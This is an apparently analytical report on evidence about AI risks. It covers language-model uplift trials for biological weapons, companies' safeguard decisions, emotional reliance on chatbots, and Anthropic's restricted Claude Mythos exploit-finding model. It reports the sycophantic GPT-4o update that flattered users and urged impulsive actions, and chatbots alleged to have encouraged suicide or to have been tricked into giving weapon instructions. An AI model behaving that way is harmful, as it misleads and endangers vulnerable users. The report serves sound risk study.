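Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if it would arise by chance less than 5% of the time when the model makes no difference. In the RAND study, a gap at least as large as the one between 3.52 and 3.30 would arise by chance about 64% of the time, so it is no evidence that the models helped or hindered anyone.

The study provides only weak evidence that the models had no effect. The twelve teams' scores give a 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects that fits the data reasonably well) from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better, so the study could not exclude an improvement of more than a fifth. It does count against a much larger effect, and even another 0.8 points would leave the average plan far from workable.

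In the OpenAI study, four of the 25 biologists with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10 on one of the five tasks, compared with one of the 25 without it. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, pointed out that this was a fourfold difference. But only five people scored that high, and if GPT-4 made no difference, at least four of them would be in the GPT-4 group by chance about 17% of the time.

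Suppose GPT-4 quadruples biologists' success rate on this task, from 4% to 16%. With only 25 people in each group, the same calculation would still show no significant effect in about four out of five studies.

When a study makes many comparisons, some will look significant by luck. OpenAI therefore divided the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, for example, each would have to meet a threshold of 0.5%. The company acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy.

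Marcus argued that this single test was the right one, because the study had one obvious question, and that the correction had hidden a real risk. His case for the single test was good, but his fourfold figure is much weaker evidence. He picked it out of five tasks after seeing the results, which is the practice the correction guards against. OpenAI partly agreed with him, writing that standard tests are designed to avoid false alarms, while in this field overlooking a real danger could be much worse.

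### Virology tests and the safeguards of 2025

Models improved quickly after GPT-4. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025, measures how well people and models can troubleshoot virology laboratory procedures. Its questions leave out explicitly hazardous material, but the knowledge they test could also help someone with bad intentions. Experts scored only 21.1% on the questions that do not need an image, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI's model o3 did better than 94% of the virologists who took the test.

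Critics in 2023 thought that models offered only what anyone could look up. The result partly counters this view, because people usually learn troubleshooting through experience. But *ABC-Bench* (2026), which introduces a test of more practical biological tasks, notes that answering troubleshooting questions well does not show that a model can carry out the many steps of real research. Nor does it show that a novice would know what to ask.

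On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models had, including automatic filters that block answers about weapons and tighter protection of the weights against theft. Anthropic's policy requires these safeguards for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make such weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for earlier models. It had not established that Opus 4 could give such help, but it activated the safeguards because it could no longer rule it out.

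Anthropic's tests show why the question was hard to settle. A table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares such studies (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). In a trial of written plans, participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without a model. The ratio was 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released on the same day with its ordinary safeguards. A laboratory trial found no evidence of uplift, but its eight participants were too few to show much either way.

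OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use a computer to carry out tasks. It had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it treated the system as having "high" capability in biology and activated the safeguards its framework requires at that level.

These decisions reversed the burden of proof. In the studies of January 2024, researchers assumed that a model made no difference unless the data were strong enough to show otherwise. By the summer of 2025, the two companies were assuming that a model might be dangerous and needed strong data to rule that out. The same data can lead to opposite decisions under these two rules. RAND's scores do not show that models help, so the first rule requires no action. But the scores also do not exclude a gain of 0.8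 points, so if a gain of that size mattered, a company following the second rule would need safeguards.

The argument for the second rule is that one possible error is much worse than the other. If a company adds unnecessary safeguards, its models will refuse some harmless questions from vaccine researchers, whereas if it leaves out necessary ones, a great many people could die. However, small trials almost never rule out a moderate effect, so a company that tests its models poorly may never be able to clear any of them. This does give it a reason to pay for better trials.

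The companies applied the new rule only to safeguards, and both released their models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) proposes applying it to decisions about release as well. Before giving the public access, governments and developers would have to show that a model does not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier, or else substantially strengthen its protections.

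### How experts rated the risk

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, for which it asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic that killed 100,000. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if language models had gained several new abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Over ten years, these annual risks add up to about 3% and 14%.

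Most of the experts did not expect a model to match such a team before 2030. Tests for the study indicated that o3 had already done so in April 2025, before the institute published its results.

Taken literally, these answers imply the risk was already five times as high as the experts' starting estimate. But the 1.5% figure also assumed other abilities, and most of the experts gave it when they believed the team-level result was years away. People may also react more strongly to an imagined breakthrough than to a real test score.

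A later survey gives some support to this doubt. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people after o3's result how likely it was that humans would cause a large outbreak in 2028, deliberately or by accident. The respondents were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The median answer was again 0.3%, although the definition was slightly broader, also covering outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. The two surveys had different panels and questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the test result alone did not convince experts that the risk had increased fivefold.

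### Novices in the laboratory

The same 77 people also predicted the result of a much larger laboratory trial of novices than earlier ones. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of experience in the relevant techniques. The non-profit Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. It randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with all language models blocked.

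Over eight weeks, the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked on five tasks that together imitate how scientists build a virus from its genetic sequence, but with a harmless virus. Active Site told them what to achieve, but not how to do it or which materials to use. The models' safety filters were off, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced each sample.

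The trial's main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to the best models of the time did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%), so access made no detectable difference.

Other measures were slightly more favourable to the models. On four of the five tasks, more people succeeded with models than without, although none of these differences was significant in the whole group. The clearest difference was in growing human cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, and it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. People with models also completed that task about six days earlier and generally got further through the steps of each procedure. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that access to language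 models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

The models helped least with choosing pieces of DNA, because they often recommended the wrong ones. Participants who used the models more did not do better. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because some manual skills are easier to learn by watching. Over the weeks, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while participants without models became more convinced that models would have helped.

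Like the earlier studies, this one could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned it assuming that 18.8% of people without models and 40.4% of people with them would complete the central tasks. So few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore much stronger evidence against a very large effect than against a modest one.

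Parry and colleagues found that most forecasters had expected more from both the novices and the models.

| Median forecast of novices completing the central tasks | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Experts had therefore underestimated how well models would do on a virology test and overestimated how much the models would help a beginner in a laboratory. These errors are compatible because the test measures how well a model answers questions written by experts, whereas a beginner in a laboratory has to ask the questions, notice wrong answers and do the work by hand.

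When 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the result, their median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their median estimate was 0.7% for a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without. They saw novices' skill as relevant to the danger, but a fivefold increase in the success rate only roughly doubled their original estimate.

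The trial is also the best public check on Amodei's forecast. It took place about two years after his testimony, at the early end of his range. The safety filters were off, so they cannot explain why so few people succeeded. Models in the summer of 2025 did not supply all the missing pieces, at least for novices. The evidence is weaker for July 2026, the end of his range, because no trial of this size has reported results for that year's models.

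### Newer models and more skilled users

By December 2026 most of the models in the Active Site trial were more than 18 months old. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations to see what had gone wrong. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reported that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, so a lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. They also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. A repeat of the trial might therefore have a different result, though better advice would not prevent failures that had other causes.

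Experts disagree about how much misuse is prevented by the need for tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by practice and cannot easily write down. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), who also work with SecureBio, argued that the simplest routes to misuse require only basic laboratory skills. The Active Site trial gives each side some support. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because people normally learn it from a teacher, but more than half of the participants without models managed it. However, few people in either group completed the whole sequence, even with eight weeks, free materials and a working laboratory.

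*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet on eight sets of biological tasks done on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, contrasts this with the laboratory trial and suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. That gap could narrow if machines do more of the physical work. *ABC-Bench* reports that an OpenAI model from 2025 wrote and ran the instructions for a laboratory robot, which then joined pieces of DNA.

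The review also suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. This fits Shevlane and Dafoe's argument that new knowledge most helps attackers who can use it but could not have discovered it. In 2026 Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a catastrophic biological attack. Those with a model averaged 0.64 out of 1, and those with only the internet averaged 0.37. The difference was statistically significant, but the graders considered no plan fully workable.

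Such results change whom developers should worry about most. The 2023 warnings concerned unskilled people, who are numerous but still face many obstacles. Trained biologists are far fewer, and each has less to learn from a model. The large laboratory trial did not include them, so its results do not show how much a model would help them in practice.

### Known attempts by late 2026

By December 2026, no biological attack was publicly known in which a language model had helped the attacker. This is weak reassurance, because such attacks were so rare before language models that a few years without one would be normal even if the risk had increased several times.

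Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (August 2026), a Norwegian article based on reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that hundreds of users around the world had asked chatbots about making biological weapons, and that in several cases the chatbots had given detailed instructions. The safeguards were therefore imperfect, but the number of questions does not show how many users intended harm or had a laboratory. Some may have been curious students, novelists or people testing the filters.

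The most serious public cases involve people with training. According to Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, Anthropic published a report on 10 September 2026 about five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Much of the research that could help an attacker also has legitimate uses, so such cases alone do not show that anyone was planning an attack. Gounder, a physician, was troubled that no law would have required Anthropic to block the conversations, which it did voluntarily.

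The five cases fit the view that skilled users are the more immediate danger, but they come from one company's monitoring of its own service, which does not cover open-weight models.

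## Emotional reliance on chatbots: a harm that was named early and given little weight

Developers carefully tested whether language models could help terrorists, but paid much less attention to people who used a chatbot for company. Some of these users came to depend on it emotionally, feeling distress when they could not use it or turning to it in place of friends and family. This harm can arise when an ordinary person uses the product as its maker intended, without any attacker. Researchers had described it decades before ChatGPT.

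### From ELIZA to AI assistants

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built the first chatbot, ELIZA, between 1964 and 1966. It looked for keywords in each sentence and applied fixed rules to rearrange the user's words (Weizenbaum, 1966). It could answer any sentence that began with "I am" by asking "How long have you been" and repeating the rest. In its best-known version it imitated a psychotherapist, who can plausibly ask such questions without knowing anything about the subject.

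Users confided in ELIZA and demanded privacy to do so, according to IEEE Spectrum. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build the program for months, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. In 1976 he wrote that very short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). His book that year, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, cautioned against confusing people with machines, according to The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.* His evidence was a handful of anecdotes. They showed how readily people confide in a program, but he did not measure whether doing so harmed them.

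Later warnings were more specific. In 2021, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind included harms from the way people interact with chatbots in their list of risks. In April 2024, Google DeepMind published *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, with a chapter on appropriate relationships between users and assistants. The chapter lists four risks: direct emotional or physical harm, fewer opportunities for personal development, exploitation of a user's emotional dependence, and material dependence on the assistant. This ethical analysis did not forecast how many people would be affected or how soon.

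OpenAI gave ChatGPT a voice in September 2023. Within days, the company's head of safety posted that she had just had a "quite emotional, personal conversation" with it, The New Republic reports.

### Less than a page in the GPT-4o system card

In May 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o, which could hold a spoken conversation and respond about as fast as a person. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024) describes what the company did about each risk it had identified.

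| Risk | What OpenAI reported doing | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Set the model 172 problems from hacking competitions | Low |
| Biological weapons | Compared experts and novices who had the model with others who had only the internet | Low |
| Persuasion | Surveyed more than 3,800 people about the voice version, and tested articles and chats separately | Medium |
| Acting without human help | Ran 100 trials of tasks such as obtaining computing resources | Low |
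| Emotional reliance | Noted remarks that users made during early testing | None |

OpenAI described the risk of emotional reliance well, writing that talking to the model might help lonely people but could also reduce their need for human contact and affect healthy relationships. It added that a model that remembers personal details could encourage dependence. Some early users had written to the model as if they had a bond with it, for example "This is our last day together." OpenAI said these cases appeared benign and that it intended to study the subject further. The discussion took up less than a page in a chapter on effects on society. OpenAI reported no test of emotional reliance or safeguard against it, and named no result that would have delayed the release.

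None of the first safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta set a threshold for emotional reliance. Google DeepMind published its framework only a month after its report on assistants. The closest category in any of the frameworks was OpenAI's persuasion category, which concerned changing people's opinions. OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025.

The omission is understandable because the companies designed these frameworks for catastrophes. But a small risk to each user can add up to a catastrophe if enough people use the product. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot caused one extra death a year for every 100,000 users. With 500 million users, that would be 5,000 deaths a year, a scale that OpenAI's 2025 framework calls severe harm. No single conversation would look like a disaster, and a test for help with weapons would not detect the problem.

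### The trial by OpenAI and MIT

OpenAI carried out the further study it had promised. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a trial that the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran with 981 people, who agreed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Questionnaires measured how lonely people felt, how much they saw others, how emotionally dependent they were on the chatbot, and whether they used it compulsively.

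On average, participants finished slightly less lonely than they began, but also socialised slightly less. Every participant had a chatbot, so either change could have had another cause, such as the season or a holiday.

The finding that attracted most concern was that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, saw other people less, and were more dependent on the chatbot. This held even after the researchers allowed for how participants had felt at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, so this finding is only a correlation, even though the study was an experiment. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result.

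The random assignment gives better evidence about the chatbot's design, and those results were less alarming. For the same amount of daily use, both voices were associated with less loneliness and dependence than text, though this advantage disappeared among heavy users. People given personal topics became slightly lonelier than those with a free choice, but less dependent. These comparisons are still imperfect, because the version people received affected how long they talked (6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text). Once the researchers adjusted for time, they were no longer comparing exactly the groups that had been randomly assigned.

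The participants were also unlike the people critics worried about most. Their average age was 40, nearly three-quarters had never used a companion chatbot, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how chatbots affect teenagers who talk to them for hours every night.

Other studies found benefits. Fang and colleagues cite several in which chatbots reduced loneliness, at least briefly. In experiments by Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 3% said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. The Harvard result is stronger evidence than the survey because it comes from a randomised comparison, but it covers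 a week at most, so it doesn't rule out harm to a few people who rely on a chatbot for much longer.

### The update that flattered its users

A month after the trial appeared, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users whether or not this was good for them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, as well as flattering users.

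OpenAI traced the problem to the last stage of training, in which a scoring system rates the model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The company had added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new score rewarded agreement. OpenAI thought that several changes that had each looked useful alone had together weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

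The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests of its abilities and behaviour, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by "a malicious user", although OpenAI also checked how the model answered questions about suicide and health. No test at that stage measured sycophancy, and the company's research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update, which it later called "the wrong call".

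The update reached all users on Friday, 25 April 2025. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI could do this because the model ran on its own servers. But about 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days of bad advice could have reached many of them.

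Nobody has established how many people the update harmed, if any. The episode is good evidence that OpenAI's tests could miss a change in a model's behaviour, but not that the change made users ill. Accounts of individual crises had begun to appear around this time. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) responded to one, an article by the journalist Kashmir Hill about people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling". Such accounts can be evidence that a chatbot encouraged a delusion, but not of how common this is.

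### The lawsuits and Character.AI's bankruptcy

The most serious allegations concern young people who died. Character.AI let users create chatbot characters and talk to them as friends, therapists or romantic partners. In 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after a romantic and sexual relationship with one of these characters. That October his mother sued the company, alleging that its chatbot had abused him emotionally and sexually and that this had led to his death. Other families also sued. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the company settled several of these cases in 2026 on secret terms.

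In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI over his suicide. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied responsibility. Also in August, it acknowledged that its safeguards had sometimes failed in sensitive situations, and named long conversations as an area to improve. This matters because the users most attached to a chatbot are likely to have the longest conversations with it.

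A lawsuit can reveal evidence that researchers never see, especially the full record of what a chatbot wrote. That record may prove that a company's product behaved terribly. Proving that a user who died by suicide would otherwise have lived is much harder, because many things usually contribute to a suicide. The Character.AI settlements left that question undecided, since a company may settle because it expects to lose or because it wants to avoid costs and publicity.

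Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. A later article by Harrison Dupré reports that the service had legal fees and had always cost more to run than it earned, so the bankruptcy is not necessarily a verdict on companion chatbots. Its users' conversations then became an asset for sale. Forty-two state attorneys general tried to block the sale, citing more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a Character.AI chatbot that had posed as a therapist during a consumer group's test and promised that anything the user shared would stay "just between you and me". Breaking that promise would be a separate harm, regardless of what caused any user's death.

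### How many people show signs of crisis or reliance

In October 2025 OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users showed signs of mental distress or emotional attachment to ChatGPT. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people counted in more than one group. If ChatGPT still had at least 500 million weekly users, as it had in April, 0.15% would be at least 750,000 people.

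OpenAI warned that such rare events are hard to count. When only 0.07% of users are real cases, false alarms can easily outnumber them. Even clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's replies in these conversations were acceptable.

The estimates also do not show that ChatGPT caused the distress. In American government surveys, about one adult in twenty reports having seriously considered suicide in the past year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are suicidal. The suicide and psychosis figures are best read as measuring how many vulnerable people depend on the quality of the model's answers. The attachment figure comes closer to measuring the predicted harm, because people have to use ChatGPT to become attached to it, but attachment can be harmless.

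*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup and a research group at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and these people reported more loneliness. This survey has a similar limit, since the researchers said they could not tell whether loneliness led people to AI, AI made them lonelier, or something else explained both. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, which suggests that chatbots had not replaced friends for most young people.

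The early warnings were right that people would become attached to chatbots through ordinary conversation, though neither Weizenbaum nor Google DeepMind said when this would happen. Many people are now attached to chatbots, even if they are a small share of users. How severe the harm is remains the least certain point. The worst alleged cases are deaths, but no good study shows how much chatbots raise or lower the risk of suicide across all their users.

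### Why the danger received so little weight

The best-supported explanation for why assessors gave this harm little weight is that they were looking for malicious people. OpenAI said this was the focus of the safety tests that could block the April 2025 update. The habit went back to the tiers of misusers that the company had drawn up for GPT-2, which had no category for lonely users. Refusals, the usual safeguard against misuse, also don't help much when the user asks for nothing forbidden and the harm builds up over months of friendly conversation.

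Some of the harm also appeared only with mass use. If 0.15% of users show heightened attachment in a given week, there is about an 86% chance that a group of 100 testers includes none of them. OpenAI said that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice on a scale it had not seen even a year earlier. But this explains only why the company did not know how many people would be affected. Weizenbaum had noticed the attachment with very few users, and OpenAI's own testers noticed signs of it in 2024. Fang and colleagues also cite earlier research in which some Replika users felt that the chatbot had its own needs, which they had to meet.

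The evidence for a commercial motive is more mixed. Companies gain when people enjoy a chatbot and return to it, and OpenAI relied on these signs of success when it overruled its testers in April 2025. The Decoder describes an earlier push at OpenAI to make ChatGPT more empathetic and human-like. This shows that the incentive shaped the product and at least one release decision, but not that OpenAI knew users would be harmed and went ahead anyway. The company withdrew the update within days, although many users had liked it. Character.AI is a clearer case of a business built on attachment, though the business is not profitable.

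The lack of an agreed measure is the weakest excuse for giving emotional reliance little weight. OpenAI had no agreed measure of dangerous persuasion in 2024 either, but it still surveyed thousands of people and set a threshold. Emotional reliance is hard to define, and OpenAI had to write its own guide to separate healthy from worrying use. Even so, its trial with MIT used existing questionnaires and lasted four weeks, less than the time between GPT-4o's release in May 2024 and its system card in August. A trial that short could not have detected harm that develops slowly, but it would have given OpenAI some evidence to consider.

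In October 2025, more than a year after the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI made emotional reliance part of the standard safety tests for its future models. On deliberately difficult conversations involving emotional reliance, it judged 51% of replies from the August 2025 version of GPT-5 acceptable, and 98% of those from the October version. OpenAI wrote both the test and the standard for passing it, so the 98% score does not show that the problem was nearly solved.

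## Claude Mythos in 2026: a model withheld because it could break into software

Developers overlooked emotional reliance partly because their safety tests concentrated on malicious users. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of what such users might do with it. The model could find weaknesses in software and write code to exploit them, so the company gave it only to chosen organisations that could repair the weaknesses first. Critics compared the announcement to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 and again suspected a publicity stunt, but Anthropic had much more evidence than OpenAI had in 2019, and outsiders could check part of it.

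### Finding a flaw and building an attack

Nearly every large program contains mistakes, and some let an outsider make the program do things its makers never intended. Security researchers call these vulnerabilities. An exploit is code or data that uses a vulnerability, for example to crash a computer or take control of it.

Someone might find a vulnerability by noticing that a program never checks how long an incoming message is. Building an exploit is usually harder, because the attacker has to work out which message would give them control and then get past other defences. The Firefox browser, for example, runs each website's code in a sandbox, a process cut off from the rest of the computer. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that one serious flaw is usually not enough to take over Firefox, so attackers generally have to chain several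 exploits.

An attacker must find a flaw and then build an exploit for it, while a defender can repair the flaw without knowing how to exploit it. A model that only finds flaws still leaves the attacker to build the exploit, which is the harder step. If it can also build exploits, it could let people carry out attacks they could not have built themselves. Working exploits also help defenders by proving that suspected flaws are real.

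### The announcement of 7 April

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos found thousands of serious vulnerabilities within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

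*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers tested the model. They put a program and its source code in a closed environment and gave Mythos a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. They ran many copies of Mythos, each starting from a different file, and used a final copy to check whether the reported flaws were real and important. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000.

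To measure how well the models could build exploits, the researchers reused flaws that Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in Firefox. Opus 4.6 had turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos succeeded 181 times. In another test, on about a thousand open-source projects, the researchers used a five-level scale to grade the worst failure each model could cause. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and never went higher. Mythos reached the fifth level, full control, on ten programs.

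The researchers ran the Firefox test on a program that imitated part of the browser without its sandbox and other defences, so these exploits alone would not have taken over anyone's computer. Anthropic's system card shows that nearly all the successes relied on the same two flaws, and that without them Mythos fully succeeded in only 4.4% of attempts. The comparison is still good evidence that Mythos was much better than Opus 4.6 at this task, but it does not show that Mythos could exploit most flaws.

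Carlini and colleagues also reported that engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training had asked Mythos to find a way into a program overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. This is only an anecdote, but it bears on who could misuse the model. If Mythos can do the expert's work, the people it helps most are no longer only those who could almost write an exploit themselves.

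Outsiders could not check most of the findings, because more than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched and publishing them would have helped attackers. For some of the vulnerabilities, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a document. Once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had it in April. Until then, outsiders cannot tell from the hash whether the document describes a vulnerability.

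Anthropic wrote that other developers would soon have similar models, and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic expected defenders to benefit more in the long run, as they had from earlier tools for finding flaws, but thought attackers might have the advantage at first if developers released such models carelessly. Neither forecast included a date or a number, but there was a good argument for the first. Mythos's ability to break into software had come from general improvements in coding and reasoning, which every leading developer was pursuing, rather than from training specifically for that purpose.

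### How Project Glasswing was meant to work

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join.

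The plan followed the security industry's practice of coordinated disclosure. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had objected in 2019 that GPT-2 had no vendor to notify and no fix to wait for. The case for a delay is much stronger for Mythos because there were vendors to notify and fixes to wait for. The delay would help only if the partners could repair their software before somebody else released a similar model.

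A flaw stays dangerous for a while after a fix is released, because attackers can study the fix to find the flaw and then attack people who have not installed it. Experts used to need days or weeks to turn a fix into an attack. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reported that in a later test by Anthropic, Mythos wrote an exploit for an already public Windows flaw in 31 minutes. Defenders therefore had to both write and install fixes faster.

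### Whether the claims were hype

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, thought the restriction was reasonable, though he acknowledged that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to attract attention. He looked up the OpenBSD repair and confirmed that the code around it was 27 years old. He also quoted maintainers of widely used software, including Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, who said that AI-written reports of flaws had been mostly worthless until "something happened a month ago, and the world switched".

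That testimony is good evidence of a danger from AI in general, but weaker evidence about Mythos, because the people sending those reports mostly had to use models that were already available. It could even support the critics, who argued that the danger existed before Mythos.

In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the writer and computer scientist Cal Newport recalled experiments from 2024 in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of the known flaws it was given, and noted that Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 unknown ones. On CyberGym, a test in which a model has to trigger known flaws, Mythos scored 83.1%, compared with 66.6% for Opus 4.6. Newport considered this solid but incremental progress.

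He was right that the ability was not new. The CyberGym result is less persuasive, because scores have little room to rise near the top of a test, and the share of failures fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%. Also, a model only has to cause a crash to succeed on CyberGym, while Anthropic's main evidence was about taking control.

Critics widely cited an experiment by Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took flaws from Anthropic's announcement, cut out the relevant code and showed it to eight smaller, cheaper models. All eight recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. Only one fully explained the subtler OpenBSD flaw, although another came close. Fort concluded that the system around a model, which chooses where to look and checks the answers, matters more than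 the model.

Fort acknowledged that the experiment left out much of the difficulty. Mythos had started from a whole program, while the smaller models received the faulty function and, for OpenBSD, a hint about what to consider. When Fort later showed the models the repaired FreeBSD code three times each, only one correctly reported no flaw every time. Most kept reporting a flaw that was no longer there. Semgrep, another company that sells tools for checking code, gave several models the right files but no hints, and none found either flaw.

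AISLE's results show that small models can recognise some serious flaws once something has narrowed the search, but not that those models could have replaced Mythos in Anthropic's tests. AISLE argues that its system can narrow the search, and its record of more than 180 confirmed flaws supports this, but the company has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

The best-known negative result came from curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Curl's founder, Stenberg (2026), reported in *curl up 2026 summary* that somebody with access to Mythos scanned curl for him in May. Mythos listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg and his colleagues found that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability of low severity. He concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing".

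Curl is an unusually hard test. Other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 repairs in the preceding months, so few easy flaws remained. But AISLE reported that its system still found six more vulnerabilities after Stenberg's team had repaired the one Mythos found. Mythos was not clearly better than existing tools on curl, though Stenberg cautioned that he could speak only about that one program.

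The security expert Bruce Schneier seemed impressed at first. In April, his *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) called 271 "an extraordinary number". By June, his *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) described the project as a fantastic public-relations move and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He objected that hardly any of the flaws had been repaired and that Anthropic was withholding the details. The complaint about secrecy is fair, although some secrecy was necessary to protect users. But the missing data show only that Anthropic had not proved Mythos was better.

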